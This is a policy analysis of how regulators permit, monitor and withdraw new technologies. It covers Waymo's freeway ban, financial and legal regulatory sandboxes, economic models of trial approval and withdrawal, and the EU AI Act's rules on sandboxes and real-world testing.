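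The DMV called the Waymo cars' repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made changes meant to fix the problem. The new order applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, so Waymo cannot test empty cars on the freeway either. It will last until the company shows that its corrections work.

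Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. The five areas affected were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars continued to operate on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

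The order is consistent with Waymo's good overall record. A dangerous fault that appears only in one setting can have little effect on an average over 270 million miles, and a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people at once. Human drivers make that mistake too, but they make it independently of one another, whereas if Waymo's software misreads a type of barrier, every car in the fleet may misread it until the company changes the code.

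A regulator can order a partial withdrawal more easily than a complete suspension. If the DMV's only choices had been to cancel the permit or leave it alone, it would have had to take a service with a good record off the streets or tolerate the work-zone failures until someone was hurt. It could choose a narrower measure because California's permits specify the roads and conditions a car may drive in, and because Waymo can keep its whole fleet off freeways by changing its software.

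The order also had weaknesses. The public did not learn about it until 17 November, six days after it took effect, though passengers had been riding on those freeways and workers standing beside them. Waymo had also returned to the freeways earlier in the year after corrections that proved inadequate. Before it lifts the restriction again, the DMV could ask for tests in a range of realistic work zones, including layouts that Waymo's engineers have not seen.

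## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and legal services, 2016 to 2026

Unlike a car crash, a bad loan or bad legal advice can go unnoticed by the customer for years, or forever. Regulators who allow experiments in finance and law therefore depend heavily on what firms and customers tell them.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applications in May 2016. More than 50 countries have copied it, and EU law now requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. Economists have learned a fair amount about how the British sandbox affected participating firms, but very little about how it affected those firms' customers.

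### How the British sandbox works

An applicant to the FCA's sandbox must meet five criteria. Its product must be intended for the UK financial market, be a genuine innovation and offer consumers some benefit, and the firm must be ready to start testing and need the FCA's support. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a firm has a stronger case for support if its product doesn't fit the existing rules well, or if full authorisation would cost too much for a short test. Having a large compliance department weakens its case. The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to the first round. Ellis's *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* lists HSBC and Lloyds among those accepted, so large banks could evidently qualify.

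Each firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and build in protection for customers. Tests are usually short and involve a limited number of customers. In the early years they ran for six months, and firms had to report regularly on how the product was working.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, its guide for applicants, states that the programme is not "regulatory exempt". Firms still need authorisation for any activity that normally requires it, but the FCA tailors the process and limits the authorisation to the agreed test. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules if they are too burdensome for the test, but it cannot waive national or international law. If it can offer neither a waiver nor guidance, it may issue a "no enforcement action" letter, promising not to discipline the firm over the test. The letter lasts only as long as the test, and customers can still claim against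 the firm. Many participants may therefore receive a narrow licence and some advice without relief from any rule.

After submitting a final report, the firm leaves the sandbox. It can then apply for permanent authorisation, agree with the FCA that it does not need any, or rethink the business. Firms have been able to apply to the sandbox at any time of year since August 2021, according to *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022).

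### Whether it helped firms raise money

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) used a commercial database of investment deals to follow 56 start-ups that entered the sandbox between November 2016 and April 2019. The firms joined in five groups, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with those that entered later. They also compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never took part.

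In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money. Entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half. Over two years, that would mean roughly one extra funding round for every four firms. The amount raised increased by about 15%, or $700,000 on an average deal.

The 15% estimate is less reliable than the estimated change in probability. Most firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With that method, the percentage can depend on whether amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. However, they got similar results from statistical models better suited to data with many zeros.

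Most of the benefit came in the first two quarters after entry, and it faded after about two years. Since a test took six months, many investors must have committed their money before anyone knew the result. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. They also infer that the FCA's advice reduced legal uncertainty, because firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), they add that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and patented more.

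A lender can raise capital and survive by overcharging its borrowers, so none of these outcomes shows whether customers were better off. The economists wrote in 2020 that it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a law professor's review of the first ten years, quotes the economists' later caution that the results do not show sandboxes to be "unambiguously welfare-enhancing".

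Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, cast some doubt even on the benefit to firms. They matched sandbox firms one to one with other start-ups of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms were larger and 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in any given quarter. But they did no better after entering the sandbox than before, which suggests that the FCA picked stronger firms rather than making them stronger.

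The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their funding analysis, and their estimate is so imprecise that a gain of 3.1 points is well within its margin of error. They also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry over the following year and more of them raised money. They read this as a benefit to the whole industry, since a newcomer can copy an arrangement that the FCA has already accepted. The evidence for this wider effect is weaker, because a promising business idea could attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups at about the same time.

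### The charge of riskwashing

If investors treat admission as a certificate, customers may too. Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, argue that the sandbox appears to control the risks of financial technology, but its design helps firms bring those risks to market with a regulator's endorsement. They call this "riskwashing". They want more bodies to have the power to block a product, so that approval does not rest with an agency that has committed to helping the firm.

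Allen also argues that regulators learn from an unrepresentative group of firms, because joining a sandbox is voluntary. A company that designed its product to comply with the law has no reason to join, and neither does one that claims the law does not apply to it. The regulator also hears mostly from the participating firms and has a stake in their success. Allen cites Doug Sarro's research on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms, where regulators kept applying the special terms long after firms had nominally left. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after customers had been harmed.

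Defenders reply that the sandbox lets a regulator shape a product before it reaches the mass market. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, says in The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* that the sandbox has helped firms identify consumer protections and build them into their products. The FCA made the same point in its 2017 review, citing the safeguards it had devised with firms for individual tests. Without the sandbox, some of those products would presumably have reached customers with less scrutiny.

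The FCA and its critics both argue mainly from the sandbox's design, the FCA citing the safeguards it added and critics citing bad incentives. Neither argument establishes whether the safeguards worked or whether customers lost money. The FCA could help settle this by comparing complaints, compensation and losses at former sandbox firms with those at similar firms that were authorised in the usual way.

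The critics have firmer evidence on cost. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. According to the report, regulators could answer most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. If firms mainly need advice, an advice office is cheaper than a sandbox and puts no customers at risk.

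### Upstart's no-action letter

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used a lighter arrangement, the no-action letter, and issued its first to the AI lender Upstart in September 2017. Upstart's software considers applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. This information can help people who have borrowed little before, but it can also act as a proxy for race, and US law forbids racial discrimination in lending. The bureau's staff said they did not currently intend to recommend action against Upstart under that law. In return, Upstart agreed to report for three years on the applications it received, how it decided them and whether its model widened access to credit.

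In August 2019 the bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart's tests had found no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under its agreed plan. Upstart had supplied the results itself, and the bureau released only a summary, so outsiders could not check them.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported on an experiment with loan applications that differed only in the applicant's university. Upstart's platform would have charged a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, but later agreed to let a law firm examine its model as an independent monitor. The letter's learning condition had produced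 averages for all applicants, and the question of how the model treated particular universities arose only from an outside group's experiment.

The bureau renewed the letter in November 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the bureau needed time to review them. Upstart asked to end the letter instead of waiting, and the bureau agreed that June. Because Upstart could keep lending without the letter, it could also drop the reporting duties attached to it. A data-sharing condition is much stronger when the firm cannot operate without the permission, as with California's permits for driverless cars.

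The bureau closed the no-action programme the same year. It called the programme ineffective and complained that some firms had publicly claimed benefits the bureau had expressly not given them. This is close to what Brown and Piroska call riskwashing, though here the regulator raised the objection.

### Counting complaints in Utah

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020, several years before the state set up an office for AI. In most of the United States, only lawyers may own a law firm or give legal advice, and many people cannot afford a lawyer. The sandbox lets companies with non-lawyer owners, trained non-lawyers and software providers offer legal help if they report data on their services. The court first approved the sandbox for two years but extended this to seven in May 2021, so it now runs until 2027.

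*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that participants had delivered 76,216 services by January 2024. The sandbox office had received 14 complaints, nine of which concerned one of three defined harms: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise a legal right, or the purchase of an unnecessary service. That is one complaint about harm per 8,468 services. The evaluation also gives a rate of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints would make it one per 5,444.

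These numbers are reassuring about obvious failures, such as a company taking money and doing nothing, but much less informative about bad advice. Someone who lost a legal right through ignorance may never find out, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the person who made it dies. Customers also have little incentive to report problems, because the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* says the office does not help resolve individual complaints.

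The complaint rate has fallen sharply. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reports 11 complaints by the end of June 2022, or one per 2,123 services. Over the next 19 months, participants delivered more than 50,000 additional services, and the total rose by three. The services may have improved, but their mix also shifted from wills and family cases toward military and immigration work. Immigrants may be reluctant to complain to an official body, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean less harm.

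Most of the services also provide little evidence about the boldest part of the experiment, because lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement delivered about 79% of them. Non-lawyers delivered 13,932. If all nine complaints about harm concerned non-lawyers, their rate would be one complaint per roughly 1,550 services, more than five times the published rate. Only one company in the "high innovation" category ever received authorisation, and it withdrew without serving anyone.

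No one systematically collects equivalent data on Utah's ordinary lawyers, so they can't be compared with the sandbox's providers. Waymo's researchers could compare its cars' crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes, but Cornett and colleagues had no baseline. They work for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that also designed the model on which Utah based its sandbox, but they openly describe the data on quality as "extremely limited".

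Auditing a random sample of cases would test the services better than waiting for complaints, because an experienced lawyer can spot errors that clients miss. The sandbox office completed only three audits in the period, all of companies in the "moderate innovation" category. The auditors found no substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. Leaders of the sandbox told the evaluators that they had too few resources and had devoted too many of them to low-risk companies. The office had stopped taking applications by early 2023, and the court did not tell it to resume its paused work until September 2024.

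Participants also complained that they had no clear way out of the sandbox. A company that performs well cannot tell whether it will have a permanent licence after 2027, which makes it harder to justify the cost of building a service.

### What happens at expiry in South Korea

South Korea has more experience of permissions expiring. Its sandboxes began in January 2019, and by the end of that year the government had approved 195 of 278 applications, according to Asia Economy. A firm can get a demonstration exemption to test a product that the existing rules obstruct, or a temporary permit to sell one while the government writes suitable rules. Both originally lasted two years and could be renewed once, and the government was supposed to change the law in that time.

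Ministries often did not revise the rules in time, and by 2021 the first exemptions were approaching their final expiry dates. A firm could meet every requirement and still have to close because a ministry was slow. Asia Economy's *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced... Preventing Business Suspension Even After Expiration* describes the remedy in one programme. If a firm had shown that its product was safe and officials had begun revising the law, it could convert its exemption into a temporary approval that lasted until the revision was finished. In the sandbox for information and communications technology (ICT), ministries had to revise the relevant rules within four years, and a permit continued if they were late. Asia Economy's *Increased Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox... Mandatory Regulatory Reforms Within 4 Years* notes an exception where the change required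 a new statute, so firms waiting for parliament had less protection.

The government has also lengthened the terms. Kim reports in *Extension of Financial Regulation Sandbox Special Period* that the maximum term in the financial sandbox rose from four years to five and a half. In December 2025 Asia Economy reported a further reform that allows up to six years for a demonstration exemption and five for a temporary permit. The reform also requires officials to complete the legal revision, which they previously only had to begin.

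Lucentblock, a platform that sells small shares in buildings, entered the financial sandbox in 2021 and had to extend its exemption because the National Assembly had not yet legislated. The Assembly passed the necessary amendments on 15 January 2026, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Amended Legislation Establishes Legal Ground for Introducing and Circulating Security Tokens* (2026). *Fintech 2026* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that firms can now issue such digital securities under the general law, where previously they could do so only in the sandbox. This was a success for the sandbox, but it took more than four years. Home-sharing companies are still waiting for a change in the law and operate under demonstration exemptions, although their business model is over ten years old.

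Approvals have been easier to produce than new laws. Asia Economy reports that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry alone had helped 518 companies win exemptions by May 2025, with the annual number rising from 51 in 2020 to 112 in 2024. Yun (2026), in *Care Robots*, finds that many approvals in the ICT sandbox repeat earlier ones, such as those for self-service storage in cities. A fast track has made repeats easier still since April 2025. Quick repeat approvals are fairer to the first firm's competitors, but they also reduce the pressure on ministries to change the rule. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, replaced its repetitive drone exemptions with a general rule within two years.

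Firms seem to be losing interest in the ICT sandbox. Applications fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and to 33 in the first seven months of 2026. The government approved 51 projects in 2024, 45 in 2025 and eight in the first seven months of 2026. AI companies are an exception to the decline in demand. Kakao Mobility and the delivery company Woowa Brothers, for instance, needed exemptions to train their systems on unedited street footage, which shows faces and number plates. One start-up applied in May 2026 to test an AI care robot, and four months later officials were still discussing whether it was a medical device or a welfare aid.

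In August 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised to make it mandatory to revise the law and to open a single support centre for South Korea's eight sandboxes, which six ministries run. Lee Won-woo, a law professor at Seoul National University, doubts that a shared centre will help unless somebody has the authority to settle disputes between ministries. A duty to revise the law also cannot bind the National Assembly. The government could still require each ministry to publish a decision before a permit expires, giving its reasons for legalising the product, ending the trial or extending it. Firms would then know the decision in advance, and a ministry could no longer extend a permit simply because it was undecided.

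## Formal models of permission, learning and withdrawal, 2019 to 2026

The drug Makena stayed on sale for years after its confirmatory study failed, and South Korean ministries let permits continue because they had not revised the rules. Economists have built models to estimate the losses from such delays, how much evidence a regulator should demand before granting permission, and how fast it should let a product spread. The models cannot supply the probability that a particular system is dangerous, but they show how much outcomes depend on that probability and on what the regulator does after a trial goes badly.

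### How much evidence to ask for

Suppose an AI system is either good, and worth $10 million a year to society, or bad, and costs society $60 million a year. If q is the probability that it is good, a year of use is worth 10q − 60(1 − q) million dollars on average. That is positive only if q exceeds 6/7, or about 86%, so a regulator who had to decide at once would approve the system only above that break-even point.

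*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research before a regulator decides whether to approve its product. Everyone sees the results, which change q, the probability that the product is good. Nobody can reverse an approval. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good, while the regulator gains only if it is. Under the best policy, research continues until q either rises to an upper threshold S, when the regulator approves the product, or falls to a lower threshold s, when the company abandons it.

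The company in effect chooses s, because it can stop paying at any time. If the regulator raises S, approval costs more and the company gives up sooner. A stricter standard therefore keeps out more bad products but also more good ones.

Henry and Ottaviani compare arrangements that resemble stages in the history of American drug law. A company that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application stops its research as soon as q reaches the regulator's break-even point. A regulator that can always ask for more evidence, as the FDA could after 1938, holds out for a higher S. If the regulator can fix S before the research starts, as the FDA could after 1962, its best choice is a level in between, which keeps the company researching for longer. Both sides prefer this to open-ended demands for evidence, which supports Ranchordás's advice to publish the criteria for a trial beforehand.

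If research or delay is costly enough, however, total welfare is highest when the company can make its single application. This result depends on counting the company's own gain from approval as welfare, so a regulator that cares only about the public would not accept it.

### When the regulator can withdraw the product

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a second stage in which people keep learning about the product while they use it. This creates a third threshold, z, at which the regulator withdraws the product. This threshold lies below the break-even point. The regulator should tolerate a small expected loss for a while because use still produces evidence, and the evidence may improve.

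The company in this model earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so if left alone it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Making it pay for all the harm solves this problem if it also captures all the benefit of a good product. But some products, such as vaccines, also benefit people who never buy them. Full liability then makes the company give up on testing too early, release too late and withdraw too soon. When these wider benefits are large, Henry and colleagues would drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

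Initial leniency is much safer if withdrawal is prompt. The economists assume that the regulator commits to z in advance and enforces it immediately and at no cost, though they acknowledge that the FDA has struggled to order timely withdrawals.

A company may also prefer not to find out whether its product is harmful. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that can divert resources from development to investigating harm. The regulator can act only after launch. If it fines firms for proven harm and otherwise leaves them alone, evidence of harm can only cost the firm money, so the firm does not investigate. If it bans products whose harm is unknown and takes all the profit from those whose harm is known, the firm still gains nothing by investigating. To encourage investigation, the regulator has to depart from the penalties that would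 otherwise be best, for instance by limiting fines.

A conditional exemption partly avoids this problem, because the regulator can refuse entry until the firm accepts a learning condition. The firm still decides how thoroughly to investigate, which is a reason to have someone else run the tests.

### The value of waiting

A regulator that permits an irreversible release gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose the system described above has a 90% chance of being good. It is then worth 3 a year on average, so an irreversible release is worth 30 over ten years. If the regulator waits a year for a test that settles the question, society loses the first year's 3 but uses the system for the other nine years only if it is good, which is worth 81 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 51 more than immediate release, even though immediate release passes the break-even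 test.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a technology such as generative AI, which could spread through the whole economy. An old technology has quality Q_O, which grows at rate g_O. A new one has quality Q_N and grows faster, at g_N. With probability μ the new technology will cause a disaster, which arrives at rate λ and costs each sector using it δ × Q_N a year. With probability η, a sector that has adopted the technology cannot switch back. A sector should adopt it only when

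αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on. If η were zero, the right side would be zero and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better, so irreversibility is the only reason to delay in this model.

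Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the technology will cause one, so more sectors can safely adopt it. In the economists' numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

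In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that it does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices less of the total. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The economists obtained the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters, and they chose the figure of one half for irreversibility themselves. They also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors adopt the technology, so in their model a trial yields no more information than waiting.

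### Learning that requires use

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) assume that a regulator can learn the effects of an activity only by allowing it. They find that the regulator should block an activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of undoing it is above a certain level.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being good. A year of full release then loses 4 on average. If that year reveals whether the system is good, and the regulator keeps only good systems for nine more years, those years add 72 on average. The expected total is 68 minus k/5, because there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator has to undo the release and lose k. The release is therefore worth allowing if k is below 340. If k were 400, the regulator should not allow the release, but if it had already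 allowed a bad system, it should still undo the release, since nine more years would lose 540.

Some dangers of AI probably show up in laboratory tests, while others appear only in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm can scale up its technology but never scale it back. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns. They prove that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Among rules with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters because a regulator may announce a strict limit and then lose the will to enforce it.

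*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why a tax may be a poor substitute for a cap. In their model, a firm that sees no accident becomes slightly more confident and carries on, even where a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If accidents are rare but enormous, the firm may continue until one happens, whereas a hard cap stops it regardless of its confidence.

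Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that developers are more optimistic about risk than society is. A developer that must pay for any harm therefore expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but it cannot observe their beliefs, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get a lower rate. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance. This is less likely to hold where developers underestimate the harm or could not afford to pay for it.

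Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution that closely resembles a conditional exemption. The regulator first allows either full release or only a trial with a limited number of users, and later approves or withdraws the system based on the results. A trial with n users produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which information is certain and α is between 0 and 1. Each additional user therefore raises the probability by less than the one before. If κ is the whole population and α is 0.3, a trial on a tenth of the population has about a 50% chance of producing information, and a trial on a hundredth has about a 25% chance.

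In this model, some trial is always better than refusal as long as the regulator can reverse the release. This follows from the assumptions that the first few users provide a great deal of information and that a trial has no fixed cost. Harm to others is also proportional to the number of users in the model, so a tiny trial can do little damage. If the release is irreversible, the trial loses its value, and the regulator can only approve the system or forbid it.

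### A trial worked through

The 80% system shows how much a trial's value depends on detection and enforcement. Full release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 a year, so a regulator choosing only between full release and nothing would refuse. A one-year trial at a tenth of the scale loses only 0.4 on average.

Let d be the probability that the trial exposes the system if it is bad. Suppose the regulator revokes the permission if the trial exposes a problem and otherwise allows full release for nine years. The chance that the system is good contributes 0.8 × 10 × 9 = 72. The chance that it is bad and the trial misses it costs 0.2 × 60 × 9 × (1 − d) = 108(1 − d). Without discounting, the whole programme is worth

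−0.4 + 72 − 108(1 − d) = 108d − 36.4

This comes to 71.6 if the trial always exposes a bad system and 17.6 if it does so half the time. If d is below about 1/3, the programme is worth less than refusal, because passing such a weak trial leaves the probability that the system is good below the break-even point of 6/7. At d = 0.2, the trial itself loses only 0.4, while the full release that follows loses 14.4.

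A regulator that revokes only half of the systems it exposes gets the same result as one whose trials detect half as many.

| Chance that the trial exposes a bad system (d) | Value if the regulator revokes every exposed system | Value if it revokes half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 | 50.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 17.6 | −9.4 |

Delay has a similar effect. If the trial always exposes a bad system but the regulator takes four years to remove it, roughly as long as it took with Makena, the value falls from 71.6 to 23.6. With d = 0.5 and the same delay, refusing the trial would be better.

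The programme is also worth more if the regulator can tell a clean result from an uninformative trial. Suppose the trial has a 50% chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, but the regulator knows which has happened, as in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. The regulator can then refuse full release after an uninformative trial, which raises the programme's value from 17.6 to 35.6. A regulator could get better at telling the two apart by planting known faults in a trial and checking whether the firm's monitoring finds them.

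So far the model has assumed that the trial can do only limited damage. Suppose a bad system also causes an irreversible loss L during the trial, which lowers the programme's expected value by 0.2L. At d = 0.5 the programme was worth 17.6 without this loss, so the trial is not worth running if L is above 88, which is less than a year and a half of the harm a bad system would do at full scale. If a bad system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the loss, the limit would be 880.

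The limit on L rises from 88 to 358 with perfect detection, but only because the rest of the programme is worth more. Detecting the fault at the end of the trial does not prevent a loss during it. A smaller trial reduces the danger if the loss depends on the number of users, but helps much less if a single user could cause the whole loss, for example by getting the system's help with a biological weapon.

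### Lobbying, dependence and updates

The regulators in these models pursue the welfare of society or consumers, and firms cannot pay to influence them. Guerreiro and colleagues call regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape policy for their own benefit, a significant risk but do not model it. In the worked example, lobbying would reduce the share of exposed systems that the regulator revokes. A firm would lobby hardest for its most profitable product, so the regulator's record on minor products may not hold for an important one.

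The models also largely leave out users' growing dependence on a product. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the chance that a sector is trapped with a technology as fixed, however long the sector has used it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren come closer, since they let a firm deliberately raise the cost of undoing its activity. They suggest that Facebook's integration with WhatsApp made a break-up more expensive. But the cost can also rise without the firm planning it, as users drop their old tools and employers stop training people to do the work. A longer trial would then expose more bad systems but make them harder to withdraw.

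Finally, in most of the models, a product is either good or bad and never changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe as researchers find ways to reduce the harm, but they don't let a safe one become dangerous. Developers update AI systems often, and an update can introduce a fault after the trial has ended. Suppose a perfect trial shows that a system is good, and updates then give it a 5% chance each year of turning bad. After three years without another test, the probability that it is still good has fallen to about 86%, the break-even point at which a regulator should stop allowing it.

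## AI sandboxes and real-world testing in the EU and the UK, 2021 to 2026

Economists' models of trial permissions assume a regulator that can watch a trial closely and stop it if it goes badly. The European Union's AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021 and enacted in 2024, relies on national authorities to do both. Under the Act, a developer can test a system in a regulatory sandbox or test a high-risk system on real people outside one. In an emergency, it can also ask to supply a high-risk system before the usual checks are finished.

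"High-risk" systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. EU lawmakers have postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the Act currently offers developers temporary relief from requirements that do not yet apply.

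### Inside an EU sandbox

To enter a sandbox, a firm and a national authority agree a plan that covers the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. The firm can then develop, train and test its system under supervision before putting it on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57*, an annotated copy of the main provision, shows that these tests may take place in real-world conditions. The Act requires a limited period but does not specify its length.

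The authority advises the firm on meeting the Act's requirements. When the firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and the results. Conformity assessors and market regulators must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their work to a reasonable extent, but the firm still has to pass the conformity assessment.

A participant remains liable for any damage it causes to others. But if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for infringing the AI Act. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so this protection could be valuable once those rules apply. The Act gives it to "prospective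 providers", so it may not cover firms that already have a system on the market.

If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the risk must be reduced. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the firm's participation. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act. The authority also keeps its ordinary supervisory powers.

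National authorities must report every year on results, incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. Details about individual systems are in the exit reports, which the Commission may read only if the firm agrees, and the public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A firm whose test went badly can therefore keep the full account from regulators in other countries, where a similar product may soon arrive.

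### Whether a sandbox relaxes any rule

The OECD treats relief from rules as typical of a sandbox, but the AI Act is ambiguous about whether its sandboxes provide any. On the narrow reading, they only protect firms from fines. A participant can still be in breach of the Act, so the authority can order corrections and an injured customer can sue. This puts the sandbox between a waiver and non-enforcement, because the breach remains but the authority has no discretion to fine a participant that followed the sandbox's rules.

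Firms also need little relief while a system stays in the laboratory, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. This exclusion, reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

There are good arguments for the broader reading too. Supplying an unassessed high-risk system to an employer would normally count as putting it into service, but under the Act's definitions a real-world test does not count as long as the firm meets all the conditions. This exempts the firm from having to complete the assessment before the test, although a firm can also get this exemption without joining a sandbox.

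Data protection law normally restricts the use of personal data collected for a different purpose. Article 59 contains an exemption, available only in a sandbox, that lets participants reuse such data to develop certain systems in the public interest, provided that anonymous or synthetic data would not do. The processing may not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) describes as particularly challenging. For instance, a developer could train a diagnostic tool on old hospital records but not use the results to change those patients' treatment.

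The Act also directs authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". A lenient authority could interpret a vague requirement generously, and people outside the sandbox might not know. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that firms might deliberately choose the least stringent sandboxes. The broader reading is right about personal data and real-world tests, but participants get no general exemption from the high-risk requirements and must eventually meet them, even if they find them too demanding.

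### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

RGPD's *Article 60*, which reproduces the 2024 text, sets out what a company must do if it wants to test, for example, software for screening job applicants at a real employer before completing the conformity assessment. The company first sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The plan covers the test's purpose, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring.

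Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, a company may start testing if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval. American drug trials can begin on similar terms, but they also need an ethics committee's approval. Article 60 requires an ethical review only where another law does.

The company must register the test in an EU database, though the public cannot see the entry unless the company consents. A test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months without the authority's agreement, but must notify the authority and explain why. Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants, so the authority has to judge from the plan whether the test is too large.

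Applicants must give informed consent before they take part. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company must tell them the nature and objectives of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data. Consent is a weak protection in recruitment, because someone who needs the job may be afraid to refuse. Police forces can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards.

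The employer must also be able to reverse or disregard the software's recommendations. This condition limits the harm more than any other. A recruiter can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list, as long as somebody notices the mistake before the job is filled. The condition also rules out many trials whose effects could not be reversed.

After a serious incident, the company must notify the authority and reduce the risk immediately. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly. The authority can demand information, inspect without warning, and suspend or end the test itself. The company is liable for any damage.

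Article 60 does not include the sandbox's protection from fines. If a company ignores one of the conditions, its test also falls outside the definition that keeps testing from counting as a market launch. Once the high-risk rules apply, that company could face penalties for supplying an unassessed system. American law treats experimental medical devices similarly.

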